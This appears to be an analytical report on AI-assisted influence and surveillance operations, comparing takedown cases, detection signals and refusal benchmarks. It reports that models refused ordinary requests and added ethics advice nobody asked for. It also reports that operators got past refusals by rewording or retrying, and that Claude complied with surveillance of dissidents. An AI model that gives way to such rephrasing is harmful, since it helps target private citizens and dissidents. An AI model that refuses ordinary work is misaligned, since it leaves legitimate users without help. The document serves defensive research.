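Operators also hide their accounts from the developer, as the Iranian users of Claude did. In a hacking case from Anthropic's September 2026 report, an attacker spent about three weeks using another organisation's stolen API key, a code that gives software access to a model. Blocking a stolen key stops the attacker only until they steal another, and it also interrupts the customer's service.

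### Models outside any developer's sight

A tip to another AI company does not help if the operator runs a model privately. CopyCop, the Russian network that grew out of sites like DCWeekly, is the best-documented example. Recorded Future judges that the network now runs altered versions of Llama 3, based partly on a login page for a private chatbot hosted on infrastructure tied to John Mark Dougan. A television interview with Dougan also showed a script that called software for running models locally.

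The operators now appear to use small models that other people have altered to remove restrictions, and such alterations can make a model worse at following instructions. Some published articles contained model-generated notes that the source text was unclear. Recorded Future thinks the choice of model makes these mistakes harder to avoid. The network still grew in 2025, and better open-weight models should make the mistakes less common.

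Recorded Future (2024) found that, after earlier press and industry reports exposed the network, CopyCop changed its hosting in the United States and left fewer traces of AI in its articles. Publicity that helps other investigators can therefore also teach operators what to hide.

Documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company, suggest that Chinese contractors are building open-weight models into their products. Goldstein and Benson released the files through Vanderbilt University in *The GoLaxy Documents*. According to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, the collection runs to 399 pages and describes AI personas designed to win the trust of particular people. The two researchers interpreted the files in a New York Times opinion piece, which The Salt Lake Tribune also ran as *The era of A.I. propaganda has arrived, and America must act* (2025).

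They wrote that GoLaxy's AI platform works with DeepSeek-R1 and that the company had already deployed its technology in Hong Kong and Taiwan. They also counted profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress. GoLaxy denied building a bot network, profiling individuals or supporting activities in Hong Kong and Taiwan. When The New York Times asked GoLaxy for comment, parts of its website began to disappear, including a section on its government relationships. The deletions suggest GoLaxy wanted to hide those connections, but they don't show that its personas worked.

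The dates also limit what the documents can show about open-weight models. The Hong Kong work concerned a 2020 security law, and the Taiwan work preceded the January 2024 election. Neither campaign could have used DeepSeek's R1, which was released in January 2025. For Taiwan, the documents record only a recommendation to use bot networks, not evidence that anyone ran them. They describe personalised conversations but contain no examples.

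Ohlberg (2026) reports in *Outsourcing Influence*, written for the German Marshall Fund, that companies in China's large market for monitoring and steering public opinion are adding models such as DeepSeek-R1 to their products or building their own models on top of them. But fully autonomous systems still seem to be mostly in testing, and human operators do much of the work. Researchers who examined the inauthentic accounts in GoLaxy's files found them at an early stage and saw no sophisticated campaigns.

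Ohlberg expects the models to help most with foreign languages, because these companies have few staff who can write them well. The Chinese groups behind the data centre and tariff posts got this help from ChatGPT. A contractor with a capable private model could produce similar comments without leaving prompts or work reports for OpenAI to find.

These cases show that operators have alternatives, but not that bans are driving them to open-weight models or how often a ban makes them switch. CopyCop's move has no known link to a ban, and GoLaxy had an obvious domestic supplier in DeepSeek. The Chinese user who asked ChatGPT to plan the Takaichi campaign said colleagues were already running models locally.

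### What a ban costs an operator

Nobody outside the companies can calculate how many banned operators return. By October 2025 OpenAI had reported on more than 40 networks, including hackers and scammers as well as influence operations, but it gave no return rate. The return of "Stop News" is known because OpenAI caught it twice. When a banned operator isn't caught again, outsiders can't tell from the public record whether it gave up or came back unnoticed.

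The returns are some evidence that losing access to a commercial model is inconvenient. If the "Stop News" operators had found a private model just as good, they would have had little reason to risk using ChatGPT again. But their return suggests that opening new accounts was easy. The Bangladeshi operator who rotated through 29 Claude accounts seems to have treated losing one as routine.

That operator probably relied on another company's model too. Claude wrote at least 1,500 image prompts for the fake news videos but could not generate the pictures, so Anthropic thinks the operator took the prompts elsewhere. Banning the operator from Claude would have cut off the stories and prompts but not the image tool. To stop both, Anthropic would have needed to identify the other company and send it useful evidence.

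A ban is likely to matter more when an operator has a deadline or a complicated system to rebuild. An operator who loses access a week before an election may not recover in time, whereas "Stop News" had no obvious deadline and could resume at any time. Software designed around Claude may need substantial changes before it works with another model. A user who only wants 50 short tweets can switch much more easily, since even a small open-weight model can write them.

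## What operators obtained and which signals exposed them

How much a ban hurts an operator depends partly on what the operator used the model for. The table compares 19 influence operations using case reports from the companies that disrupted them, OpenAI for the first ten and Anthropic for the other nine.

| Operation | Main use of the model | Reported refusal | First known lead | Breakout category |
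|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese "cyber special operations" | Editing status reports | Yes, the plan against Takaichi | Not stated | Not stated |
| "Data Center Bandwagon" | English comments and images | Yes, insults about a dissident | Not stated | Not stated |
| "Tech and Tariffs" | Comments, articles and cartoons | Partial, a monitoring system | Not stated | One |
| "Fish Food" | Posts and comments in several languages | Not stated | Not stated | Top of Three |
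| "No Bell" | Articles and posts about Africa | Not stated | Lead from Meta | Low Four |
| "Stop News" | Comments and articles, later video scripts | Not stated | Meta's threat report in 2024, not stated for 2025 | Three in 2024, Two in 2025 |
| International Burke Institute | Promotional posts | Not stated | Generated social media posts | Low Three |
| "Dark Clark" | Internal reports | Not stated in press accounts | Not stated in press accounts | Five |
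| "Bogus Bylines" | Revising articles, writing comments | Not stated in press accounts | Not stated in press accounts | Four for articles, Two for comments |
| "Trolling Stone" | Articles and comments about an alleged cult leader | Not stated | Not stated | Low Four |
| Radio Lengo Songo | Scripts, posts and staff paperwork | Yes, naming people as militants | Tip from INPACT and All Eyes on Wagner | Four |
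| Russian state media desks | Translating, editing and captions | Not stated | Internal detections | Not stated |
| Three Iranian institutions | Plans, manuals and persona systems | Not stated | Internal investigations | Three |
| "Deadshot" (UAE) | Dossiers, testimony and briefings | Not stated | Internal investigations | Three |
| Malaysian election platform | Code to run fake accounts | Yes, several in full or in part | Internal detections | Two |
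| French agency's news sites | Writing and rewriting articles | Not stated | Investigations in the region | Two |
| Bangladeshi fake news | Headlines, stories and image prompts | Not stated | Internal investigations | Three |
| MEK-aligned network | Impersonation and profiling | Not stated | Internal investigations | Two |
| Kenyan campaign | Batches of 50 tweets | Not stated | Tip from OpenAI | One |

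"Trolling Stone" and the last five operations have no established link to a government. For the others, the evidence of one ranges from a named institution to little more than the users' probable location.

### Which help mattered most

The next table ranks six kinds of help by how much each seems to have changed what operators could do. The ranking is a judgement based on the published descriptions, and its middle positions are the least certain.

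| Rank | Kind of help | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Translation and fluent foreign-language text | New reach in a few cases, saved labour in the rest |
| 2 | Code and account management | Saved labour |
| 3 | Volume | Saved labour |
| 4 | Planning | Saved labour for people working alone, polish for institutions |
| 5 | Personas and images | Mostly polish, with one serious exception |
| 6 | Internal paperwork | Polish |

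Models sometimes let operators communicate with people whose language they did not know. The clearest example is one of Anthropic's surveillance cases, in which a user who worked in Chinese and knew no Arabic spent several days trying to recruit informants in Syria. Claude drafted the messages in Syrian dialect, translated the replies as they arrived and checked whether the deception was convincing. Without a model, the user would have needed an Arabic speaker willing to take part.

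The Iranian operators of "Bogus Bylines" benefited similarly when ChatGPT tailored their columns to American outlets. In both cases, a reader would decide whether to trust the text. The comments about power prices were also in colloquial English, but nobody read the accounts that posted them.

The best example of help with code is the Malaysian platform, which Anthropic linked to a technology company in Istanbul. The operators used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build dashboards that ran about 1,000 fake X accounts. A dashboard setting controlled how many artificial views each target received, and one request was for a million views on the account of Malaysia's prime minister. The platform also used census and electoral data to target voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies.

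A technology company could presumably have written such software itself, so Claude probably saved its programmers time. Artificial views don't count as reach either. Code still ranks above volume because an operator can keep using a finished program after losing access to the model that helped write it.

Models most obviously save operators labour by producing content in volume. The organisers of "Trolling Stone" wanted each fake account to post 20 times a day, which would be tedious for a person. In the Kenyan case, Anthropic concluded that the model mainly added volume and an appearance of authenticity. DCWeekly, which Wack and colleagues studied from outside, is the only case with a measured increase in output.

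The value of help with planning depended on who received it. With Claude's help, one person could run the five lines of the Emirati operation, whereas the Iranian institutions already had staff to write manuals. ChatGPT refused to help a Chinese user with a campaign plan, but the user already had a draft and the campaign went ahead.

Personas and images mostly made operations look better without bringing them an audience. The French agency's network had more than 250 commenting accounts, many with faces generated by another AI tool, but it attracted little attention.

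The exception is the MEK-aligned operation, in which Claude read about 8,400 of a real activist's Telegram posts to copy the activist's style. The imitation let the operators exploit the trust of contacts who were already willing to talk to the activist's account. The operators also had almost 52,000 archived messages from such conversations analysed to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran.

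Internal paperwork comes last because operators could have written to their superiors without a model. The exception is Radio Lengo Songo in Bangui, where Claude's recommendations on whom to fire may have affected people's jobs.

### Team-sized output and small audiences

Anthropic makes strong claims about labour, comparing the Russian state media users to a team of trained editors and saying that low-resourced operators achieved far more than they could have alone. In the same report, Anthropic finds that most of the influence content it discovered drew "little or no authentic engagement".

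Both claims can be true, because the first is about producing articles and the second is about attracting readers. The French agency's network published roughly 127 articles on each of its 70 websites. Hiring people to write and translate that many articles would have been expensive. But the network still had to persuade readers to visit unfamiliar websites, and publishing more articles did not solve that problem.

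Anthropic also attributes the low engagement to its having disrupted several operations before they could build an audience. It includes the French network among these, but the explanation is only partly convincing there. The network's sites were already publishing near-identical articles on 11 September 2025, and Anthropic's report covers activity it disrupted from December onwards, so the network had at least eleven weeks to find readers. That is a short time for a newspaper to build an audience, but it suggests that mass production didn't bring quick success.

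Saved labour matters more directly in surveillance than in propaganda, which is worth almost nothing if no one reads it. Anthropic describes a Chinese intelligence unit that monitored religious groups and had shrunk from many teams of analysts to a single office, which used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Each finished file could be useful to a security service without reaching an audience.

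Low engagement is also an old finding. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) reported "no significant audience increase due to our services". Sadek and Fulde-Hardy also found limited reach, and note that researchers often choose names, such as "Bad Grammar" and "Spamouflage", that reflect the content's spammy quality.

Models have improved greatly since 2024, so the early results can't establish what operators can do now. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that generative AI can raise the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but considers their effect on public opinion an open question.

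### How typical the published cases are

Google's reporting offers a partial check because it covers influence operators as a group as well as individual misuse. *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) examines how government-backed hackers and influence operators used Gemini, Google's language model. According to TechTarget, the research took place during 2024. Google defines influence operators as those who try to sway online audiences "in a deceptive, coordinated manner", for example through fake accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic use a similar definition.

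The report has chapters on influence operators linked to Iran, China and Russia. Google's *Exploring the real-world misuse of generative AI by threat actors*, a white paper on the same research, lists their tasks as research, content creation and translation. Among hackers, Iranian groups used Gemini most, followed by Chinese and North Korean groups. Russian groups used it little.

The comparison table shows a different country pattern from Google's ranking, which covers hackers and measures how much they used Gemini. Of the table's 13 operations with some link to a foreign state or its territory, seven are Russian, three Chinese, two Iranian and one Emirati. These counts don't show which country uses AI most for influence, because the table includes only case studies that two other companies chose to publish, and one Russian case might involve far less use of a model than one Iranian case.

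The tasks match better, since the published cases also include a lot of translation and content production. Research is less prominent in them, although the data centre group did ask for public information about Li Ying. Companies have little reason to build a case study around someone looking up facts. The published cases therefore probably overrepresent uses such as doctrine files and staff-scoring systems relative to routine questions, which makes operators look more inventive than they usually are.

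The white paper reports that Google's security measures restricted the generation of malicious content. The 2025 report describes attempts to get around Gemini's safeguards as basic and based on publicly available prompts. Neither finding includes a refusal rate, so they don't show whether five reported refusals in 19 cases is high or low.

Google's overall judgement in January 2025 was that AI was "not yet the game-changer it is sometimes portrayed to be" (quoted in FDD's *America’s Adversaries Use AI for Malign Influence, But Not to Great Effect*, 2025). That judgement had barely changed by February 2026, when Google reported on activity in late 2025 and wrote that it had not yet seen hackers or influence operators achieve breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally altered the threat. Google (2026) also announced that it had disabled accounts and strengthened both its security controls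 and the Gemini models, but it did not separate the effects of the two types of safeguard.

Google's judgement is broadly consistent with the low Breakout ratings in OpenAI's and Anthropic's cases, but it predates "Dark Clark", the first operation OpenAI rated Category Five. All three companies may also be missing the same careful users.

### Which signals a single request can reveal

In its October 2025 report, OpenAI wrote that a meaningful share of threat activity falls into a "gray zone", where the same prompt could be innocent or abusive depending on context. Its examples were translating text, modifying code and creating a website. The signals in the next table differ in whether a request-level safeguard would have access to that context.

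| Signal | Could one request reveal it? | What it showed in the published cases |
|---|---|---|
| Access from a blocked country | Not from the text, unless the user mentions it | Where users probably were |
| Prompt language that doesn't fit the requested voice | Yes, but it is weak evidence | That users may have been posing as somebody else |
| Batch requests | Yes, if one prompt asks for the whole batch | Mass production, and links between accounts with the same template |
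| Self-description | Yes, if it comes in that request | Employer, purpose or both |
| Uploaded documents | Yes, in the conversation that contains them | Aims, methods and internal organisation |
| Generated text that matches posts | No | That the output left the model, and which accounts used it |
| Shared web infrastructure | No | That outlets posing as independent had one operator |
| Tips from platforms, journalists or rival developers | No | Identities and activity outside the developer's records |

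Even a single message can contain language that contradicts the user's story. In a case of suspected espionage, OpenAI noticed that users who claimed to work for a Hong Kong consultancy wrote in Simplified Chinese characters, although people in Hong Kong typically use Traditional ones. A model could have detected the mismatch too, but many people from mainland China also work in Hong Kong.

Batches are also ambiguous, because they can come from ordinary commercial work. Every prompt from the French agency's software specified a fixed format, exact character limits and three or four internal links per article. An agency might use the same instructions to produce ordinary web pages that rank well in search engines, and the company behind the network did sell digital advertising. The work was deceptive because it used false bylines and published opposing versions of the same story.

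Some users were open about their deception. The Bangladeshi operator wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". In an unrelated fraud case, users in Cambodia gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked ChatGPT for tax advice. A safeguard could act on such remarks immediately, although it should allow for jokes and fiction.

Text matching can work even when operators edit the output. The user behind "No Bell" sometimes asked ChatGPT to leave out long dashes, which many readers associate with AI. On a Ghanaian website, somebody deleted the dashes after ChatGPT produced the text. This garbled a sentence but left enough of the original for OpenAI to recognise it. Matching that tolerates such edits produces more false matches, particularly for short comments that many people might write.

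Social media platforms make some infrastructure evidence public. A Facebook Page in the "Trolling Stone" network claimed an editorial address in Argentina, but Facebook showed that its managers were in Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan. A Page about Kenya in the "No Bell" network had previously been called "Farmtown5". A request for a model to write an article would not have included either fact.

Investigators can also combine weak signals. In the invented example from the electricity campaign, one user in 10,000 worked for an operation, and the classifier flagged operators 90 times as often as other people. Suppose that a mismatch between the prompt's language and the requested voice is 20 times as common among operators, and that using a VPN is five times as common. If the signals are independent, the odds that a user with all three is an operator are

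(1 / 9,999) × 90 × 20 × 5 ≈ 0.9

which is a probability of about 47%. But the signals overlap, because anyone in mainland China needs a VPN to reach ChatGPT. If the language already suggests that the user is there, the VPN adds almost nothing, and without it the probability falls to about 15%. An investigator who counts the same fact twice will be much too confident. A match between the user's output and posts from a group of fake accounts is more valuable because it depends on evidence from outside the conversation.

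### What started a case and what confirmed it

The first signal in a case only has to justify a closer look, but later evidence has to support a ban and, if the company publishes its findings, an accusation against another company or a government. Takedown reports describe this later evidence in far more detail than the first signal.

The specific first lead is publicly known for only five of the 19 operations. Four of these leads came from outside sources: Meta provided information for "No Bell" and the first "Stop News" investigation, the investigators provided a tip about Bangui, and OpenAI provided one about Kenya. The fifth was the set of generated posts that led OpenAI to the International Burke Institute.

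Public disclosures don't establish that tips start most investigations, because companies have good reason to credit a partner by name but keep their own detection methods private. Anthropic says its systems are trained to detect signals from planning a campaign, choosing targets and writing the material. Some of the seven cases it found itself therefore probably began with the content of requests, but the public record doesn't show which.

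The same type of evidence can start an investigation or confirm a finding. The Burke Institute inquiry began with generated posts, while in the Russian state media case a post on X confirmed that Claude's text had reached Sputnik Africa. The invoices from Bangui led investigators to a customer, and the account's contents showed what that customer had made.

In its reports, OpenAI cites VPN use and prompt language mainly as evidence of who the users were. These signals may also have triggered some of the investigations, but OpenAI doesn't say so.

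Better tools may let investigators open cases on weaker signals. At an OpenAI event, company investigators Albert Zhang and Ben Nimmo said they look for deceptive behaviour and hidden coordination and don't aim to suppress political debate. Their team uses AI agents and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, to find suspicious patterns and support searches of public sources. If agents can compare thousands of accounts with little human effort, investigators could follow up on a repeated template or an odd choice of language that would once have been too weak to justify a person's time.

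## Whether refusals or account investigations did the work

Only five of the 19 operations in the earlier comparison have a reported refusal, and none of the five ended because of it, so better tools for finding suspicious accounts still matter. ChatGPT refused to plan the campaign against Takaichi, but the campaign continued. In the Bangui case, Claude refused to name people as militants, which may have protected someone. Anthropic disclosed more about how its safeguards fell short in two other cases from September 2026.

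### Users who tried again

The operators of the Malaysian election platform presented it as a defence against disinformation. They ran fake accounts and also wanted dossiers with invented allegations against an opposition politician and civil-society groups. Claude looked for evidence of some allegations and found none. Anthropic reports that Claude identified one dossier as material for political defamation, objected to language that openly evoked a psychological operation, and refused all or part of several requests. The operators negotiated milder wording and kept building towards the same capability.

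As in Bangui, milder wording would have reduced the harm only if it removed the harmful part, in this case the dossiers' false accusations, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it did. The refusals may have slowed the operators or led them to drop some requests, but they kept using Claude until Anthropic removed the account.

The second case involved surveillance but tested the same kinds of safeguards. Users linked to city-level police and state security bodies in China ran three operations for "stability maintenance", the party-state's term for suppressing unrest and dissent. In one, Claude refused to produce a weekly report. The user tried again and obtained guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control", which could mean stopping them from petitioning the authorities, summoning them for coercive questioning or watching their movements and communications.

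The other two operations produced daily reports, some about dissidents and human rights groups abroad. One user asked for the gathering point and route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. Anthropic admits that in one of the two operations, Claude "complied across many sessions without intervention".

That admission counts against both kinds of safeguard. Claude should have refused, and account-level monitoring should have detected a daily stream of reports on dissidents sooner. The ten names are a different failure, because Claude recognised the problem and then complied anyway. A safeguard that considered the first refusal when judging the next request would have had good reason to refuse again. If the user opened a new conversation, though, the safeguard would need a record of the account's earlier requests.

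### Counting false alarms

Anthropic could make Claude refuse more readily, but covert requests are rare, so most of the extra refusals would affect ordinary users. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer receives 10 million political requests, of which 1,000 come from covert operations. A filter like the one in the electricity example, which catches 90% of covert requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, would produce 900 correct flags and about 100,000 false alarms. Reviewing each flag for ten minutes would take almost 17,000 hours.

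Automatic refusals could still be reasonable given those figures. Refusing every flagged request would block nine in ten covert requests and 1% of honest ones. A developer might accept that error rate to prevent forged government documents, which few honest people request. It would be harder to justify for comments about electricity prices.

Now suppose that the 1,000 covert requests come from 20 of 2 million accounts. The odds that a randomly chosen account is covert are about 1 in 100,000. Investigators check for three signals, which are respectively 50, 20 and 100 times as common among covert accounts as among honest ones. Statisticians call these numbers likelihood ratios. If the signals are independent, the odds become

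(1 / 100,000) × 50 × 20 × 100 = 1

Odds of one to one mean a probability of about 50%. If all 20 covert accounts showed all three signals, investigators would have about 40 accounts to examine, half of them innocent. They could manage that many, and a 50% chance justifies a closer look, though not a ban. But if each covert account had only an 80% chance of showing each signal, about half of the 20 would lack at least one signal and escape.

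Multiplying the likelihood ratios gives the wrong probability if the signals tend to occur together for an innocent reason. For example, the signals might be large batches of political comments, a template shared by several accounts, and output that appears on new social media profiles. A lawful campaign agency could show all three in one job. If 200 of the 2 million accounts belonged to such agencies, investigators would find about 220 innocent accounts alongside the 20 covert ones. The true probability that an account with all three signals was covert would be about 8%, even though each likelihood ratio was correct by itself, and banning every such account would mostly ban agencies.

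Request-level and account-level safeguards also overlap more than they appear to in the example. The same filter becomes much more useful when a developer counts its flags for each account. The 20 covert accounts send an average of 50 requests each, and the filter would flag about 45 requests per account. If every honest account sent five requests and errors were random, only about 20 honest accounts would receive three or more flags. Investigators would again have about 40 accounts to examine, this time selected only by the content of their requests.

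Real errors aren't random, since a campaign volunteer who writes similar posts every day would probably trigger the same false alarm every day. Counting flags would still be an easy way to choose which accounts to investigate. The counts would also provide account-level evidence that doesn't depend on connection data or a tip.

### Operators who gave up

Takedown reports can't show how many operators a refusal deterred, because someone who gave up after one attempt leaves nothing to investigate. If 100 operators received a refusal, 80 gave up, and investigators caught the other 20, the public would read about 20 cases in which refusals failed. It would read about the same 20 cases if only those 20 operators had tried and refusals had deterred nobody.

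Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* that the company has seen actors move to open-source models when its safeguards or enforcement caused too much friction. This is some indirect evidence of deterrence, but Klein's comment doesn't separate refusals from bans, and these actors found another model.

Pushing an operator to another tool could still reduce harm if the replacement produces worse text or takes longer to set up, but Anthropic can then no longer see what the operator is doing.

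Developers could use records they already have to measure whether refusals deter users. Models sometimes answer one request and refuse a nearly identical one. A developer could compare what users did next in each case, including whether they rephrased the request, changed the subject or never came back. The comparison would need care because small differences in wording may reflect different intentions. It would also miss anyone who avoided the service because of its reputation for refusing.

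Refusals also take effect immediately, an advantage that doesn't depend on deterrence. An investigator who reads a threatening message a month after it was sent can't take it back. In the Chinese operation that recruited informants in Syria, Claude declined several requests for help with covert interrogation but still helped with the recruitment. The refusals blocked some of the worst requests but didn't make the operation unworkable.

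A refusal could also prompt a review of the account. Anthropic doesn't name a refusal as the first lead in any of its nine influence cases, although its unspecified "internal detections" could include refusals. Refusals are less useful as leads the more often the model refuses honest users.

### How often models refuse

*Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues, 2025) reports an early test that found very few refusals. The researchers gave 13 models 2,200 prompts requesting news articles, social media profiles, posts and replies for a campaign of false claims in a British election. Some prompts concerned voting rules and others named members of Parliament. The researchers did not try to get around safeguards. Only three models refused more than 10% of the prompts in any category.

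These models date from 2019 to 2024 and don't include Claude. The oldest had little or no safety training, so the result is weak evidence about current products. The more lasting finding is that refusal had side effects. Models that refused the malicious prompts generally also refused some of 50 harmless questions about elections. The three that refused most were more likely to refuse when asked to write as a right-wing person than as a left-wing one. They also refused most often when the target was a Labour woman and least often when it was a Conservative man.

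*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models with material from real state campaigns. Its system collects about a million items a week from outlets and accounts linked to Russia, China and Iran. It extracts claims that would be harmful if people believed them, excludes those that a fact-checking model rates as true, and samples 50 of the rest. The researchers then ask each model to write a social media post promoting each claim, using four versions of the request that range from a plain one to one with a cover story. None mentions where the claim came from or whether it is true.

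Another model judges the answers, counting a post as compliance if it repeats the claim at full strength or makes it worse. Its judgments matched those of human reviewers 92.3% of the time. In July 2026, compliance among 17 models ranged from 9.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 90.7% for Ministral 14B, a small model from the French company Mistral. Model size didn't explain the range. The plain request produced the highest compliance overall, which suggests that many operators wouldn't need a cover story.

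A model can comply with a request only in part. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a post every time, but repeated the claim at full strength in only 44.5% of cases and weakened it in another 35.4%. A count of outright refusals would leave out this partial help, which resembles ChatGPT's general advice on monitoring "key persons". An operator may find a weakened post useless, or may need only a minute to restore the full claim.

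The researchers also asked for posts about 50 uncontroversial facts, such as France's hosting of the 2024 Olympics, to see whether the models were avoiding politics altogether. The table compares both results for seven models. The last column is each model's non-compliance rate for state-media claims divided by its rate for uncontroversial facts, calculated from the rounded percentages.

| Model | Complied with state-media claims | Complied with harmless claims | Ratio of non-compliance |
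|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9% | 70% | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13% | 70% | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | 25% | 88% | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 34% | 96% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 95% | 11 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 63% | 98% | 19 |
| Ministral 14B | 91% | 96% | 2 |

Like the likelihood ratios in the invented example, the last column estimates how much an investigator could learn from a model not fully complying. Claude Haiku 4.5 blocked the most propaganda, but an investigator could learn little from its caution because it also did not fully comply with three in ten harmless requests. Quelle and colleagues attribute this to unrequested advice about journalistic ethics, which the judge counted as weakening the post. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the highest ratio in the table but let most of the propaganda through.

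If one political request in 10,000 were covert, even a ratio of 19 would raise the chance that a request was covert to only about one in 500. A single failure to comply could therefore add to other signals but couldn't justify an investigation by itself. The ratios are rough because the harmless set was small. They are probably also too high, since real citizens ask for posts about immigration and war, which look much more like state propaganda than a sentence about the Olympics does.

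Low compliance may also reflect censorship rather than protection against propaganda, and a refusal rate alone isn't enough to tell which. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, complied with 25% of the state-media claims, but also with only 24% of factually grounded claims that were critical of China, such as statements about the suppression of the Tiananmen Square protests. In the test of claims critical of China, Moonshot's content filter blocked 55 of the 200 prompts before the model could answer.

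*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) found a similar level of compliance in a much smaller sample. ChatGPT complied with eight of 18 disinformation and censorship requests (44.4%), so the true rate for such requests could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to two-thirds.

Anthropic's own tests of Claude gave better results, especially for single prompts. Claude handled the 600 election prompts, each judged separately, almost perfectly. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) also describes simulated conversations that imitate the step-by-step tactics of an influence operation. In these, Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 90%. The scores may be lower because individual steps reveal less than a complete request. Even with a 6% failure rate, an operator who kept trying would succeed many times.

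In a third test, Anthropic had models try to plan and run a campaign without human prompting. With their training and safeguards in place, its latest models refused nearly every task. Without the safeguards, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half of the tasks. This is good evidence that refusals can limit what an agent does when the purpose is clear. It is weaker evidence that they would limit an operator who divides the campaign among harmless-looking tasks and keeps the overall plan elsewhere.

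The tests also weaken the case for refusals by showing how easily an operator could find a more compliant model. All three Ministral models that Quelle and colleagues tested complied at least 87% of the time, and the smallest has just three billion parameters, which makes it cheap to run privately. The researchers used only English prompts and suspect that models comply more often in other languages. Many of the operations in takedown reports worked in Russian, Persian, Chinese or French.

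Many of the prompts Williams and colleagues used would be acceptable from another user, so they suggest looking for patterns of misuse across requests. They don't argue that models should have refused every prompt. Their approach is a sensible way to handle ambiguous requests, but it depends on somebody noticing the pattern in time.

### What investigations cost

Anthropic sometimes detects an operation early. In June 2026, it banned the account of a vendor that was building a commercial system to profile social media users in Iran and the Gulf. The system was still at the pilot stage, and Anthropic found no evidence that the vendor had used the system's later stages on real targets.

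A subscriber, probably a consultant in Bamako, used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform covers roughly 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. The user had the warrant requirement removed from the part that writes intelligence dossiers on phone numbers. By the time Anthropic banned the account, the service had installed the platform on its own machines with a local model, so the ban stopped further work on the software but not its use.

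If the model had refused to remove the warrant requirement, the refusal would have come at the right moment. The consultant might still have removed it by hand, but would have needed the skill to change the code safely. Account investigations can stop a project that needs months of further help, but they do little about a finished product. In propaganda, the equivalent of a finished product is an article that other websites have already copied.

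Investigations also miss an unknown share of operations. Bernard (2026) noted in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* that Google's recent bulletin on influence operations mentions no campaign that used its generative AI products. Google has described such use of Gemini elsewhere, so the omission doesn't mean there was none, and outsiders can infer little about detection from what a company chooses to publish.

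Investigations also intrude on privacy, because they usually require a person to read conversations, while automated refusals don't. In the invented example, investigators would read the histories of about 20 innocent users to find 20 covert accounts. Those histories could contain medical questions, legal problems or a journalist's notes about a source. In its published cases, Anthropic quotes operators' private messages and files, and it shares intelligence with authorities "where appropriate". Users have to trust the company to use these powers only on people who deserve it.

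The people most at risk of being wrongly suspected may be those whom covert operations target. A dissident in Iran might reach Claude through a VPN, register with a foreign phone number and write in English under a false name. Investigators have cited all of these as features of state operations. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so its rules would allow a ban even if it knew the user was a dissident. The dissident's conversations could show that they were not producing propaganda, but only if an investigator read them.

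A mistaken ban takes away a user's whole account, perhaps in the last week of an election campaign, while a mistaken refusal withholds one answer, which the user can often get by explaining the request. Anthropic's published totals don't show how often lawful political speakers are mistakenly banned. Researchers were able to measure political bias in refusals by testing them, but outsiders have no comparable way to test account investigations, which could have similar biases.

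Unclear rules make mistakes more likely. Bernard found that OpenAI's election statement prohibits "scaled campaign messaging" for or against candidates, parties and ballot measures, while its formal policy bans any use for political campaigning. A local candidate who asks ChatGPT to improve one leaflet could reasonably conclude that the statement allows it and the policy doesn't. A rule about scale also requires account-level monitoring, because a single request doesn't show how many other leaflets the same campaign has requested.

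### How developers divide the work

OpenAI has shifted its handling of influence operations towards investigation. Its Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests for and which safeguards capable models need before release. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) removed persuasion from those abilities. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse, including influence operations.

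Under the revised framework, OpenAI tracks an ability only if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and "instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI said persuasion didn't fit these criteria, but didn't specify in the announcement which ones it failed. Persuasion may well have failed the last one, because most influence operations build up slowly and platforms can remove their accounts. "Net new" is also hard to satisfy, because influence operations are much older than language models.

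Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the AI researcher Oren Etzioni criticized the decision, but that an unnamed safety researcher thought it reasonable. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found OpenAI's argument "entirely unpersuasive".

The published operations give some support to OpenAI's change, since most needed ordinary writing and translation. A test of whether a model is exceptionally persuasive wouldn't have predicted much of what the operators did with it. But under the framework, OpenAI can't sell a model that reaches the "High" level in a tracked ability until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. Persuasion no longer triggers that requirement, however good a model becomes at it.

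In May 2026, OpenAI addressed the subject again in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four systemic risks and explicitly includes influence operations. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework would remain the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, so the new document added to the company's legal commitments without reversing the 2025 decision.

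The new document covers manipulation in much less detail than the other three risks. Cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control each have three levels, with examples of what a model at each level can do. For manipulation, OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and defines no levels. It argues that monitoring models after release may address these risks better than testing them beforehand.

In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), Google DeepMind announced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation, a threshold at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further safeguards. When a model reaches such a level, the company reviews whether it has reduced the risk enough before launching the model externally.

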